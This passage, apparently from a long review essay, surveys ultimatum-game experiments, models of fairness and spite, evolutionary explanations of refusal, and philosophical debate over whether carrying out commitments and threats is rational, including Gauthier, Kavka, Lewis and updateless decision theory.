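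The same test applies to a proposer who always offers 5 per cent without thinking, an example from the discussion of *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*. If nothing else controls this proposer, even an updateless responder should take the 5 per cent, because no policy of refusal would have produced a better offer. If its owner built it to extract low settlements, the responder should refuse most of the time. Samin's readers also give an everyday example of the second case, in which a company gives its customer-service staff no authority to negotiate and expects them to send complaining customers away with nothing. The company chose this arrangement and can improve the offer, even though the employee can't.

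Origins can be hard to establish when the counterpart is a person or a state. A proposer who sincerely believes in equal gains resembles the field, because refusing its offer of 40 will not change its next offer. But a government that cared only about its own share could send a sincere believer to negotiate.

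## Is human fairness a taste or a commitment? Experiments and evolution

People turn down money in ultimatum games even when they will never meet the proposer again, and few have worked out a policy beforehand. They may simply dislike unfair offers, but they may have that dislike because it leads proposers to offer more, as a deliberate commitment would. Experiments can show what provokes a refusal, and evolutionary theorists have tried to explain how people who turn down money became common.

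### What people refuse

Güth and Kocher recall that Güth ran the first experiment with a grant of 1,000 German marks and the help of two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze. In the paper the three published in 1982, 21 pairs divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. Seven proposers offered half, and the average offer was a little over a third. When the same people played again a week later, the average fell to slightly under a third, still far more than a selfish responder would have required.

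In later experiments, responders almost always accepted offers of 40 to 50 per cent, accepted less often as offers shrank, and refused nearly everything well below 20 per cent. Given these refusals, a proposer who wants only money does best by offering about 40 per cent or half. Selfishness could therefore explain much of the proposers' apparent generosity, but not the refusals.

Confusion doesn't seem to explain the rejections either. Güth and Kocher cite a review of repeated games with changing partners, in which responders accepted low offers less often as they gained experience. In another experiment, people played 100 rounds with random partners and quickly settled on equal shares.

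Several motives could produce this behaviour. Responders may dislike unequal outcomes, or they may be spiteful, meaning willing to pay to leave the other player with less. They may want to punish a proposer who meant to treat them badly, or follow a moral rule against taking less than an equal share. Or they may have a disposition to refuse that exists because it deters low offers. These motives lead to different predictions when the experimenter changes the game.

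| Motive | Low offer from a machine, or from a proposer who had nothing better to offer | Low offer when refusing costs the proposer nothing | Offer far above half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of unequal outcomes | Refuse as often as usual | Accept | Refuse only if being ahead is very unpleasant |
| Spite | Refuse as often as usual | Accept | Accept |
| Punishing bad intentions | Refuse less often | Accept | Accept |
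| Rule of equal shares | Refuse as often as usual | Perhaps refuse | Refuse |
| Commitment against exploitation | Refuse less often | Accept, unless the disposition is too crude to tell the difference | Accept |

### Disliking inequality

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known formula for a dislike of inequality in 1999. If the proposer receives *x*P and the responder *x*R, the outcome is worth

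*x*R − α max(*x*P − *x*R, 0) − β max(*x*R − *x*P, 0)

to the responder. The number α measures how much the responder minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead.

In the laboratory, refusal leaves both players with zero, which is worth zero by this formula. A responder offered a share *s* below one half therefore accepts only if *s* is at least

α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with an α of 1/2 refuses any offer below 25 per cent, and one with an α of 2 refuses any offer below 40 per cent. No responder refuses an equal split, however large α is. The formula accounts for the main pattern with a single number for each person.

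The same taste works differently when refusal means war, because war leaves the two sides unequal. In the running example, war leaves the proposer with an expected 45 and the responder with 25, a gap of 20, and accepting 40 leaves the same gap. So a responder who applies the formula to expected payoffs will accept 40 for any α, but will refuse 30 if α is above 1/4.

A responder who thinks about how the war will end has even less reason to refuse. The winner would finish with 85 and the loser with −15, so the gap would be 100 whoever won. Accepting an offer of 25 leaves a gap of only 50. This responder would never refuse an offer that was at least as good as war, because fighting would produce more of the inequality they dislike. The standard explanation of laboratory refusals therefore can't account for anyone refusing an offer of 40 and going to war.

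People also don't always want equal amounts of money. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles, participants paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Hardly any pairs split the money equally, and the responder's share was closer to a third. Players seem to have adjusted their idea of fairness to what each had paid, much as the players with unequal numbers of aces did.

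### What else the proposer could have offered

Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) tested whether responders care about anything besides the outcome. A proposer chose between two ways of dividing 10 points. One always gave 8 to the proposer and 2 to the responder, and the other changed from game to game.

| What the responder would have received from the alternative | Responders who refused 2 |
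|---|---|
| 5 | 44% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 2 (the proposer had no real choice) | 18% |
| 0 | 9% |

A responder who cares only about who gets how much should treat the 8–2 division the same way whatever else the proposer could have offered. But responders refused it about five times as often when the proposer had passed up an equal split as when the only alternative was for the proposer to take everything. Even when the proposer had no real choice, 18 per cent refused, so some people seem to object to the division itself.

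Other experiments support the view that responsibility matters. Sally Blount found in 1995 that responders refused less often when a computer generated the offer. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which proposers could remain ignorant of what the responder would receive, and responders then accepted almost every offer.

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2021), Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that these results favour commitment, because refusing an offer from a computer, or from a proposer with nothing better to give, cannot teach anyone to make better offers. But people who simply resent bad treatment would behave the same way. The results therefore count against a fixed dislike of inequality, but they don't show what purpose the resentment serves.

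Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023), in *Ultimatum game: regret or fairness?*, explain the same results without appealing to intentions. In their theory, a responder refuses when they would regret losing the offer less than the proposer would regret not having made a better one. Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10 but could have offered 5. If the responder refuses, they lose 2, while the proposer misses out on the 5 they could have kept, so the responder has less to regret. If the alternative had been to offer 8, the proposer would miss out on only 2, and the responder would have just as much to regret.

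Varying the players' wealth could distinguish the regret theory from one based on intentions. A rich responder hardly misses the money they refuse, so the regret theory predicts more refusals when a rich responder faces a poor proposer whose alternative was to give away 8. If responders judge intentions, they should refuse no more often than before, since a poor proposer has a better excuse for keeping the money.

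The regret theory assumes that the responder refuses to force better offers in the long run. The theory therefore works in a single anonymous encounter only if the responder is committed.

### Refusals that cannot punish

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) removed the responder's power to hurt the proposer. In their "impunity game", a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their share. Refusing therefore increases inequality. Between 30 and 40 per cent of responders still refused unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary game. The rate was similar in a private version in which the proposer never learned about the refusal.

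Refusing leaves the responder further behind, so neither a dislike of unequal outcomes nor spite can explain these refusals. They can't be punishments, and in the private version they can't be protests. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that anger acts as a commitment device, making people disregard the consequences of refusing and so keeping them consistent even when consistency gains them nothing. This is plausible, but a person who thinks it degrading to accept an insulting offer would also refuse. Refusals are less common than in the ordinary game, which suggests that many responders in that game do care about what happens to the proposer.

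If anger is what commits responders to refusing unfair offers, the commitment may not last. Güth and Kocher report that responders refused fewer unfair offers after a compulsory cooling-off period, but rarely chose to wait when waiting was optional. Tight time limits increased refusals, though only until players had some practice. A proposer who can make the responder wait before answering may therefore succeed with a worse offer.

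A few people also refuse offers of more than half. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder offered 8 out of 10 would refuse only if 8 − 6β were negative, which requires β to be above 4/3. Anyone with β above 1 would throw away their own money just to stop being ahead, so this explanation assumes a very strong dislike of being ahead. A rule of equal shares explains the behaviour more simply. Commitment against exploitation doesn't explain it, because a responder offered more than half isn't being exploited. Akdeniz and van Veelen nevertheless regard these refusals as a consistent preference, because they found participants who accepted offers near the middle and refused those at both ends.

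### Spite and moral rules

If responders refuse low offers because they value fairness, they should be willing to share when they have all the power. The dictator game tests this by letting one player divide the money while the other has no say. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2014) found that some people who refused low offers gave generously as dictators, while others gave nothing. Spite fits the second group better than a commitment to equality does.

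Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, asked whether people refuse offers because they think refusing is right. In a preliminary survey, 92 per cent of those asked about offers said that half was the morally right amount, and 72 per cent of those asked about the smallest offer to accept also said half.

To test whether such beliefs affect behaviour, Capraro had 575 other people divide 10 cents in both roles. Between the two decisions, each participant chose how to pay a group of three. They could give everyone 13 cents, or give themselves 15 and the others 23 and 13. Capraro labelled the equal payment "nice" for some participants and the larger total "nice" for the rest. He assumed that people who mainly want to do the right thing would choose the option labelled "nice".

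| Payment labelled "nice" | Average minimum of those who chose equality | Average minimum of those who chose the larger total |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 41% | 35% |
| Larger total | 38% | 34% |

People who chose equality demanded more as responders, whichever option was labelled. When the larger total was labelled, the people who chose it should have included both those who follow labels and those who are selfish. Yet they demanded about as much as the group that should have included only selfish people. Capraro concludes that moral preferences have little to do with refusals and that a dislike of inequality explains them better, although his design can't distinguish that dislike from spite.

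The conclusion depends on what it means to be moral. Somebody convinced that equal shares are right would ignore a "nice" label on an unequal split, so Capraro's method would count that person as disliking inequality. Capraro shows that people who follow the experimenter's wording don't demand more than others. Wording can still affect refusals in the game itself. He cites an experiment in which people refused less often, and judged refusal more harshly, when the instructions described it as reducing the other player's payoff.

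*Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) combines both kinds of motive in one model. It adds to Fehr and Schmidt's formula a concern for what would happen if everyone behaved as you do. A player gives this concern a weight κ, between 0 and 1, and the money they actually receive a weight of 1 − κ. This concern counts against demanding more than you would offer, because two people who did that would never reach a deal.

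Suppose people value money at a constant rate, and that a responder would never offer less than they would accept. Leaving β aside, the smallest share this responder accepts is

α / (1 − κ + 2α)

If α, the weight on spite, is zero, the responder accepts every positive offer, regardless of κ, the weight on morality. If α is 1/2, the smallest offer the responder accepts is 25 per cent when κ is zero and 33 per cent when κ is 1/2. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that spite is necessary and sufficient for refusals, and that morality amplifies its effect.

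The name makes the result sound more decisive than it is. Fehr and Schmidt used the same number for a dislike of being treated unequally, and the new model leaves out intentions. The amplification occurs because a moral player puts less weight on the money in hand, which makes it easier to refuse. This doesn't necessarily mean the player disapproves of the offer.

The model accounts for both types that Brañas-Garza and colleagues found. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used the choices 96 people had made in other games to estimate that 29 per cent belonged to a type that would give away almost 40 per cent of the money as dictators but still refuse some low offers. Another 38 per cent would give nothing and refuse somewhat more offers, and the remaining third would accept anything. But the model's predicted minimum acceptable offers are far too small, averaging about 3 per cent of the money,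 compared with 33 per cent in the experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore treat its predictions as a guide to who refuses rather than to how much they demand.

### Voters and unequal peace

Participants in these experiments do not risk a war. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager 2016) comes closer to that situation with a survey experiment on how compromise, war and a foreign government's rhetoric affect approval of a president. In certain conflicts, approval depended on whether the division was fair. A leader seeking to maximize approval would prefer an equitable division and would take risks rather than settle for less.

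An extreme case shows why a leader might do this. Suppose voters in the responder's country approve of any outcome that gives them at least half the prize and disapprove of everything else. They will disapprove if the leader accepts 40, but fighting offers a 40 per cent chance of winning the whole prize and their approval. The leader is therefore better off fighting, even though war is worse for the country than the deal.

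Gottfried and Trager also found that aggressive rhetoric by a foreign leader increased support for war and reduced support for compromise. Voters, like the responders in Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, were therefore reacting to how the other side behaved as well as to what they would receive. This suggests that an offer of 40 is more likely to be accepted if the proposer makes it politely.

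The evidence for a threshold at the fair share is less secure. In *War Public References and Survey Experiments*, a symposium on the study, Arena objects that some of the main results also fit models in which voters simply prefer more to less. If so, approval would rise steadily with the country's share, and voters would dislike an unequal settlement because it gave their country less, not because it was unfair. The survey also measured approval of leaders, which is only indirect evidence about decisions to fight.

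*Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war* gives a formal model in which voters who care about fairness can cause a war even if it would lead to ten times the losses of a peace deal. This proves that a concern for fairness could cause enormous losses, but not that it often does.

If voters do punish unequal deals, their taste for fairness commits the state to refusing them, whatever its leader prefers. The leader is like Schelling's union officials, who would lose their posts if they settled for too little. Foreign governments can read opinion polls, so this commitment is easier to see than a leader's private resolve.

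### How refusal could have evolved

Güth and Kocher note that chimpanzees behave more like the selfish players of economic theory than people do. Something must therefore have made humans, or human societies, different, even though refusing an offer costs the responder money.

Brian Skyrms showed that refusers can survive anyway. In his model, from *Fairness and commitment* (2014), a population plays the ultimatum game over ten pieces of cake. Proposers demand either nine pieces or five, and responders differ in which demands they accept. Types that get more cake become more common.

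Let *q* be the share of responders who refuse a demand for nine pieces of cake but accept one for five, and suppose that everyone else accepts both. A greedy proposer averages 9(1 − *q*), while a fair one always gets 5, so greedy proposers do worse once *q* is above 4/9. Refusers lose a piece of cake whenever they meet a greedy proposer. But if there are enough refusers for long enough, greedy proposers die out, and refusers then lose nothing because nobody makes unfair demands. Refusers can then persist alongside fair proposers who would accept either demand.

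The result depends on the population's starting mix of types. From equal numbers of every type, greedy proposers who accept anything come to dominate. Fair proposers take over only when the population begins with more refusers. Skyrms argues in *Evolution of the social contract* that evolutionary models explain observed behaviour better than rational-choice models do. This model explains how refusers could last once they were common, but not how they became common.

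David Rand and colleagues (2013) looked for an explanation of human fairness in the mistakes players make. Suppose a proposer offers 1 out of 10 to a responder who would have accepted 2. When the responder refuses, she loses 1, while the proposer loses the 8 he would have kept by offering 2. Evolution should therefore eliminate stingy proposers faster than stubborn responders, and while some stubborn responders remain, proposers do better by offering a little extra.

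In their simulation, each of 100 individuals has an offer and a minimum acceptable offer, both between 0 and 1. Everyone plays everyone else in both roles, and those who earn more are more likely to reproduce. Offspring usually inherit their parent's strategy but occasionally get a random one. With the right settings, average offers and minimums rise to the levels that experimenters observe.

Akdeniz and van Veelen found that most of this rise came from how the simulation generated new strategies. Random strategies average one half, well above what selection favours, so each batch of mutants raised the averages. When they instead let a mutant differ from its parent by no more than 0.1, offers and minimums fell considerably. They found the same bias in the model by Gale and colleagues, which weakens the case that trial and error alone would lead players to a fair equilibrium.

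Weakening selection can still bring the averages up to realistic levels, but only because strategies drift around the middle of the scale when payoffs have little effect on them. At almost any given time, nearly everyone in the simulated population then has the same strategy, and the prevailing offer is barely related to the prevailing minimum. Real populations are much more varied, and proposers' offers are related to what local responders will accept.

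### What mistakes cannot explain

Akdeniz and van Veelen also devised a test for models in which refusing can only hurt the responder. In these models, a lower minimum is always at least as good as a higher one. Mistakes and mutations may keep some high minimums in the population, but they should be rarer than low ones, and the most common minimum should be zero.

They checked this against eight experimental studies in which responders stated in advance what they would accept. More responders set their minimum between 25 and 50 per cent than below 25 per cent. The models by Gale and colleagues and by Rand and colleagues fail this test, and so do Akdeniz and van Veelen's corrected versions.

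A related test concerns people who want only money but choose imperfectly. In a standard model of such people, a responder accepts a share *x* with probability

*e*^(λ*x*) / (*e*^(λ*x*) + 1)

where λ measures how reliably they pick the more profitable option. An offer of zero gives them no reason to choose either way, so they accept it half the time. They should accept every positive offer more often than that. In pooled data from 11 studies, responders accepted offers of zero less than half the time, and there was a range of small positive offers that they refused more often than they accepted. Mistakes alone would not make people refuse money more often than they take it.

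This is strong evidence that refusing has, or once had, some benefit, or that it comes with a trait that does, but it doesn't show what the benefit was. Akdeniz and van Veelen propose that the benefit comes from commitment, because people who are known to refuse get better offers, even though they lose something each time they refuse.

They build on a model by Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund (2000), in which proposers sometimes learn what a responder has accepted before. Each proposer has a usual offer but lowers it after learning that the responder has accepted less. Proposers also occasionally try slightly lower offers, which reveals who will accept them. A responder who accepts a bad offer may therefore get bad offers from other proposers later.

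Akdeniz and van Veelen simplify this by giving proposers a fixed chance of knowing the responder's minimum. They let evolution determine how far an informed proposer will go to match it. To see how this can favour refusers, suppose uninformed proposers offer 30 out of 100 and informed ones offer exactly the responder's minimum. If proposers are informed with probability *s*, responders average the following amounts.

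| Responder's minimum | Average payoff | When *s* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 − 10*s* | 27 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40*s* | 12 |

Having a lower minimum than other responders is a disadvantage as soon as proposers have any chance of finding out, whereas having a higher one benefits a responder only if *s* is above 3/4. Partial knowledge therefore pushes minimums up towards the usual offer, but not yet past it. Because minimums vary, an uninformed proposer does better to offer somewhat more than most responders require, which raises the usual offer. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's simulations, even a modest advantage for tougher responders could move the whole population towards sizeable offers, even from proposers who knew nothing about the responder.

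On this account, fairness can be both a taste and a commitment. Responders who refuse in anger are doing what they want at that moment, and they are prone to that anger because it made proposers treat their ancestors better. This doesn't settle whether it is rational for them to refuse.

Commitment can more easily explain why people refuse offers than why they demand no more than half. If proposers always know the responder's minimum, they do best to accept almost any demand. Nowak and colleagues kept demands down by excluding strategies whose offer and minimum added up to more than the whole prize. Akdeniz and van Veelen drop that restriction and suggest that real demands stay at or below half because proposers find it easier to commit. Skyrms makes the related point that proposers have an advantage because they cannot revise their offer, but neither argument explains why the split would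 be equal.

The commitment account also requires proposers to recognize who will refuse. Fehr and Fischbacher found that responders set higher minimums for the offers they would accept when future proposers could see their past decisions, so some were building a reputation. Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs of responders taken before a game, and the viewers guessed better than chance which responders had refused an unfair offer. Commitment can benefit responders even if such clues are not very reliable.

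But a responder who only looked committed to refusing could get the same good offers without ever giving up money. If such bluffers became common, proposers would stop trusting the signs of commitment, and real commitment would lose its advantage. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect the ability to recognize commitment to evolve too, but their model holds that ability fixed, so it can't show whether honest signs would survive.

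## Is it rational to refuse once the offer is made?

Suppose the responder in the running example has committed itself to equal shares, and the proposer offers 40. No one else will learn of the answer, and the two sides will never meet again. Accepting gives the responder 40, and war gives it an expected 25. Before the offer, the commitment could have brought the responder 50, but keeping it now only lowers the responder's expected payoff by 15.

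A proposer who correctly predicted the refusal and cared only about its own share would not have offered 40, since offering 50 would have left it with 50 instead of the 45 it expects from war. If it offers 40 anyway, it may have misjudged the responder, sincerely believe in equal gains, or have made a commitment of its own. Whatever the reason, the responder's commitment has failed to secure the intended offer.

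### The case for accepting

The argument that a rational responder must now accept has four premises.

1. The responder wants only as large a share as it can get, net of the costs of war.
2. The offer is on the table, and no answer can change it.
3. Accepting will bring the responder more than refusing.
4. A rational agent does whatever will bring it the most of what it wants, out of the acts still open to it.

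If all four are true, the responder should accept. But a proposer who knows this can work out that the responder would also accept 25, and will offer 25, whereas a responder with a reputation for reasoning badly would get 50.

People who resent unfair offers don't satisfy the first premise. They are doing what they want when they refuse, even if evolution gave them that resentment, as models like Skyrms's suggest it could have. The philosophical dispute is about whether the second and fourth premises hold for a responder who cares only about its own share.

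Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. Refusing 40 causes a war and nothing else that matters to the responder, so the responder should accept.

Evidential decision theory judges an act by what you would expect to be true if you learned that you had done it. The two theories differ in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take the box and leave a small prize beside it. A causal decision theorist takes the box and the small prize, because nothing can now change what is in the box, while an evidential decision theorist takes only the box, because leaving the small prize is evidence that the large one is inside.

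An evidential responder also accepts 40. It might seem to have a similar reason to refuse, since people who refuse low offers tend to receive better ones. But as Yudkowsky points out, the responder has already seen the offer, as if the box were transparent, so its answer gives it no further evidence about what the proposer decided.

On both theories, a responder that expects the negotiation should bind itself beforehand if it can. It can do this by signing a contract with an outsider that makes accepting less than 50 worse than war. The contract makes the third premise false, so the responder will refuse 40 simply because accepting would be worse for it. If it hasn't bound itself, it should accept 40.

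### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Yudkowsky defends logical decision theory, on which an agent takes into account everything that depends on how it reasons, including other agents' predictions of it. If the proposer predicted the responder's answer to each possible offer before choosing one, the responder's answer to 40 helped determine whether it was offered 40. The second premise is true if only causal effects count, but it leaves out this dependence. An updateless responder still counts the dependence after seeing the offer.

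The view is most persuasive when the proposer predicts by running a copy of the responder's program on every possible offer. The copy answers an offer of 40 the same way the responder would if actually offered 40. If the program accepts 40, the proposer has no reason to offer more. If it refuses everything below 50, it refuses 40 only in the prediction, and the proposer then offers 50, which the responder accepts without a war.

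Refusing is harder to defend when the proposer predicted nothing and would have offered 40 to anyone. An updateless responder still refuses if it couldn't have told such proposers apart beforehand and expected at that point to do better with a policy of refusing. If some proposers are adaptable and the rest always offer 40, a strict policy does better on average when more than 3/8 are adaptable. A responder who follows it and refuses a fixed offer of 40 gives up 15 for the sake of encounters that aren't taking place. A defender can answer that an agent who made an exception whenever refusing left it worse off would make one every time, since refusing an offer better than war always leaves the agent worse off once the offer has been made.

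The view still tells the responder to take $2 out of $10 if the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. Yudkowsky also objects to calling refusal a useful kind of irrationality. Someone throwing a strategic tantrum could as easily demand $9 as $5, so on that account it is unclear why people should care about fair shares in particular. The objection is reasonable, but logical decision theorists have not derived the fair share from their own principles either, least of all for two updateless agents who face each other.

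Human refusals look somewhat like a policy. Yudkowsky reports how often participants accepted each offer out of $10 and calculates what the proposer would earn on average. The last two columns cover participants who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily people question a tempting first answer.

| Offer | Accepted | Proposer's average | Accepted by high scorers | Proposer's average |
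|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

A proposer loses by offering less than half to the participants as a whole, but gains 57 cents by offering the high scorers $4 instead of $5, so the more reflective participants were the ones a proposer could exploit. Yudkowsky concedes that people in a laboratory can't read each other's programs, so one might still criticize them for behaving as if they could.

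### Gauthier on broad and narrow compliance

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the fourth premise on different grounds in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who have the same disposition, because it brings you the most you can get in practice from dealing with them. Second, once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier calls someone who does so a constrained maximizer.

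Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, gives two conditions for the first step. Everyone must do better when all are just than when all are unjust, and people must be at least "translucent", meaning that others have a reasonably good chance of telling what kind of agent they are dealing with. Under these conditions, being trustworthy benefits people more than pretending to be, because it gets them into more partnerships.

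Trustworthy people may still accept bad terms, so Gauthier needed a further argument for insisting on fair ones. He distinguished two dispositions. A broadly compliant agent joins any arrangement that leaves it better off than no cooperation would. A narrowly compliant agent joins only if it gets at least a fair share. In the running example, a broadly compliant responder accepts any offer above 25, while a narrowly compliant one that believes in equal shares refuses an offer of 40.

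Gauthier argued that broad compliance is self-defeating. If it were rational, it would also be rational for others to cooperate only when they got most of the gains, leaving the broadly compliant with very little. Narrowly compliant agents can't be exploited this way, so in a population of them, nobody gains by becoming greedy, and everyone keeps a decent share.

Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that this shows only that narrow compliance is good for the group. A person who switches to broad compliance hardly changes the number of greedy people, and can then deal with the greedy as well as the fair. Koons illustrates this with a three-player game. If one of the others is narrowly compliant and the other is greedy, a narrowly compliant player gets 2 and a broadly compliant player gets 3. If both of the others are greedy, the payoffs are 0 and 1. If both are fair, a player of either type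 gets 5. Broad compliance is therefore never worse for the player and sometimes better. Broadly compliant players are protected by other people's refusals, much as the adapters in Ellingsen's model are.

Koons proposes refusing to cooperate with the free riders too. A "recursively" narrow agent cooperates only on fair terms and only with agents who have the same disposition, so anyone who tolerates greed can no longer cooperate with those who don't. In the three-player game, a player's payoff now drops from 5 to 0 if they switch to broad compliance while the other two stay narrow. Universal narrow compliance becomes stable, but so do three other outcomes, in each of which two greedy players exploit a compliant one. The proposal therefore shows how an existing norm could last, but doesn't explain how it would begin.

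The repair is also severe. A responder that followed it would refuse even an offer of 50 from a proposer known to accept unfair deals elsewhere, and so would go to war to punish leniency. Gentler versions fail because they allow free riding again. If agents shun those who deal with the greedy but accept those who tolerate such dealings in others, an agent can leave the shunning to others without being shunned itself. Each conception of fairness also has its own recursive disposition, so two scrupulous agents with different conceptions would refuse to deal with each other.

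### Assurances and failed threats

Even if narrow compliance is a disposition worth having, Gauthier still has to show that it is rational to act on it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he defends this step for some commitments and abandons it for others.

Gauthier supports his view with an example of two farmers. Your neighbour will help with your harvest next week if you sincerely assure him that you will help with his a week later. By then your crops will be in and you will be about to retire to Florida, so you will gain nothing by helping him. But if you expected to think it irrational to help, you couldn't sincerely promise to, and he wouldn't help you. Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, counting both the opportunities it opens up and the acts it leads to. On this view, keeping your word is rational because you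 end up better off than if you had never given it.

Gauthier draws the same conclusion about Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars tonight if, at midnight, he believes you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. He is good at reading intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. Most people think it would be mad to drink once you have the money. Gauthier answers that you would willingly spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth to deliver the toxin, if that would convince the scholar. Resolving to drink gets you the same million without the uncomfortable night, so he thinks that if it is rational to accept the couch, it is also rational to make the resolution.

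Threats differ from assurances because you have to carry out a threat only if it has failed. Gauthier imagines that you threatened to let a shared lane go to ruin if your neighbour stopped helping to maintain it, and he stopped anyway. Abandoning the lane would leave you worse off than if you had never made the threat, so it isn't rational to abandon it, and a rational agent who knows this can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier had defended deterrence in 1984, and with this argument he withdrew that defence. MacIntosh (2022) likewise takes Gauthier's earlier theory to support both assurances and threats, and his later theory to support only assurances.

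Gauthier's test is whether keeping a commitment leaves you at least as well off as you would have been without it. In the running example, the result depends on the proposer. A sincere believer in equal gains would have offered 40 even to a responder with no commitment. War brings only 25, so the responder should drop its commitment and accept. A greedy proposer would have offered an uncommitted responder 25. If it misjudges the responder's firmness and offers 40, the responder may refuse, because the 25 from war matches what it would have been offered without the commitment.

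Many people would like to treat the two proposers differently in this way. But the second verdict depends on a tie, and would reverse if an uncommitted responder could have expected 26. Treating the proposers differently also gives greedy ones a reason to pretend to be sincere.

Gauthier counts more refusals as rational because he lets an agent adopt a general policy. Suppose war leaves a responder with 25, and it meets ten proposers, six who adapt to its policy and four who always offer 40. If it refuses every offer below 50, the six offer 50 and it fights the other four, for a total of 6 × 50 + 4 × 25 = 400. If it has no threshold, the six offer 25 and it accepts every offer, for a total of 6 × 25 + 4 × 40 = 310. Refusing an offer of 40 loses the responder 15, but the policy has left it 90 better off overall, so on Gauthier's view the refusal is rational. If only three of the ten adapted,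 the responder would get 325 with the threshold and 355 without it, and the refusal would not be rational.

Gauthier judges the policy by what the agent knows when it has to act, whereas an updateless agent judges it by what it expected at the start. His own example shows how his test can leave an agent worse off. Without a neighbour's help, your harvest is worth 5 to you. With help that you must later return, it is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, an average of 6.4. If you are unlucky, returning the help leaves you worse off than if you had made no deal, so on Gauthier's test you won't return it. The neighbour can foresee this, so he expects 0.8 × 10, or 8, from helping you and 9 from not helping. He doesn't help, and you get 5, while an agent who would return the help even when unlucky averages 6.4.

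### When carrying out the threat is a disaster

Losing 15 is bearable, but Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers threats that would be catastrophic to carry out. In his example, a nation believes that only a real intention to retaliate will prevent a nuclear attack, because spies would find out if it were bluffing. It also knows that retaliating after an attack would kill millions of innocent people and achieve nothing that could justify their deaths.

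Kavka mainly asks what would be morally right. He argues that the nation would be right to form the intention, because doing so will very probably save a great many lives, but wrong to carry it out. Normally we judge an intention by the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the act never happens.

He then argues that a rational and good person couldn't form the intention to retaliate at all. A determined pledge is not enough, because to intend something rationally you must see sufficient reason to do it, and here you see conclusive reason not to. You would first have to become a worse person, for instance through a re-education that left you caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares this with handing the decision to a vengeful subordinate or an automatic machine. If neither is available, your future self may have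 to take that role.

The same difficulty arises when only self-interest is at stake. In Kavka's example, a small country can deter a larger one if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. This disposition serves the country's aims even though acting on it would not.

Gauthier's earlier theory implied that if it is rational to form such an intention, it is rational to carry it out. David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), replied that forming the intention and carrying it out are separate acts at different times, and one can be right while the other is wrong. It is therefore consistent to approve of the policy and condemn what it requires if it fails. Lewis says that an officer who protects his country by standing ready to commit a massacre is right to stand ready but would be wrong to commit it, and that only a Last Judgment would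 need a single verdict on him.

Lewis raises one difficulty for his own view. To give yourself an intention, you may have to give yourself a desire that would move you to fulfil it, and fulfilling it would then be rational after all. He answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the implanted desire would clash with everything else you want.

Parfit (2001) also held that a disposition can be rational to acquire and irrational to act upon. He had earlier illustrated the point with two people on a desert island. You own a bomb and make me your slave by threatening to blow us both up. I make myself into someone who visibly ignores all threats, and my slavery ends. One day you forget this and threaten to set off the bomb unless I give you a coconut. I refuse, and we both die. Parfit thought it was rational to change myself but not to refuse the coconut, and it is hard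 to disagree. An updateless agent can reply that the same disposition freed me and that the explosion was bad luck, but it would still be choosing to die rather than give up a coconut.

Leaving the refusal to chance doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose war would leave each side in the running example with −1,000. By the formula for probabilistic acceptance, a responder that regards 50 as fair can safely accept 40 up to 1,050 times in 1,060, so it needs to fight only about one time in 106. Fighting that often lowers its average payoff from an offer of 40 to about 30, which seems a tolerable loss for deterring such offers. But when the random draw selects war, the responder must choose −1,000 over 40. Gauthier came to think that no rational agent could sincerely adopt a policy containing such an "apocalyptic" threat, because one failure would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

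### Do refusers do better?

Defenders of updateless theories often reply that agents who follow these theories end up richer. DiGiovanni (2023) raises two objections to this reply in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, with future AI systems in mind.

A causal decision theorist can bind itself to a policy before the offer arrives, and it will do so if adopting the policy at that point has good effects. Programs that read each other can make such commitments without any special theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The program influences the other side through ordinary causation, because the other side reads it.

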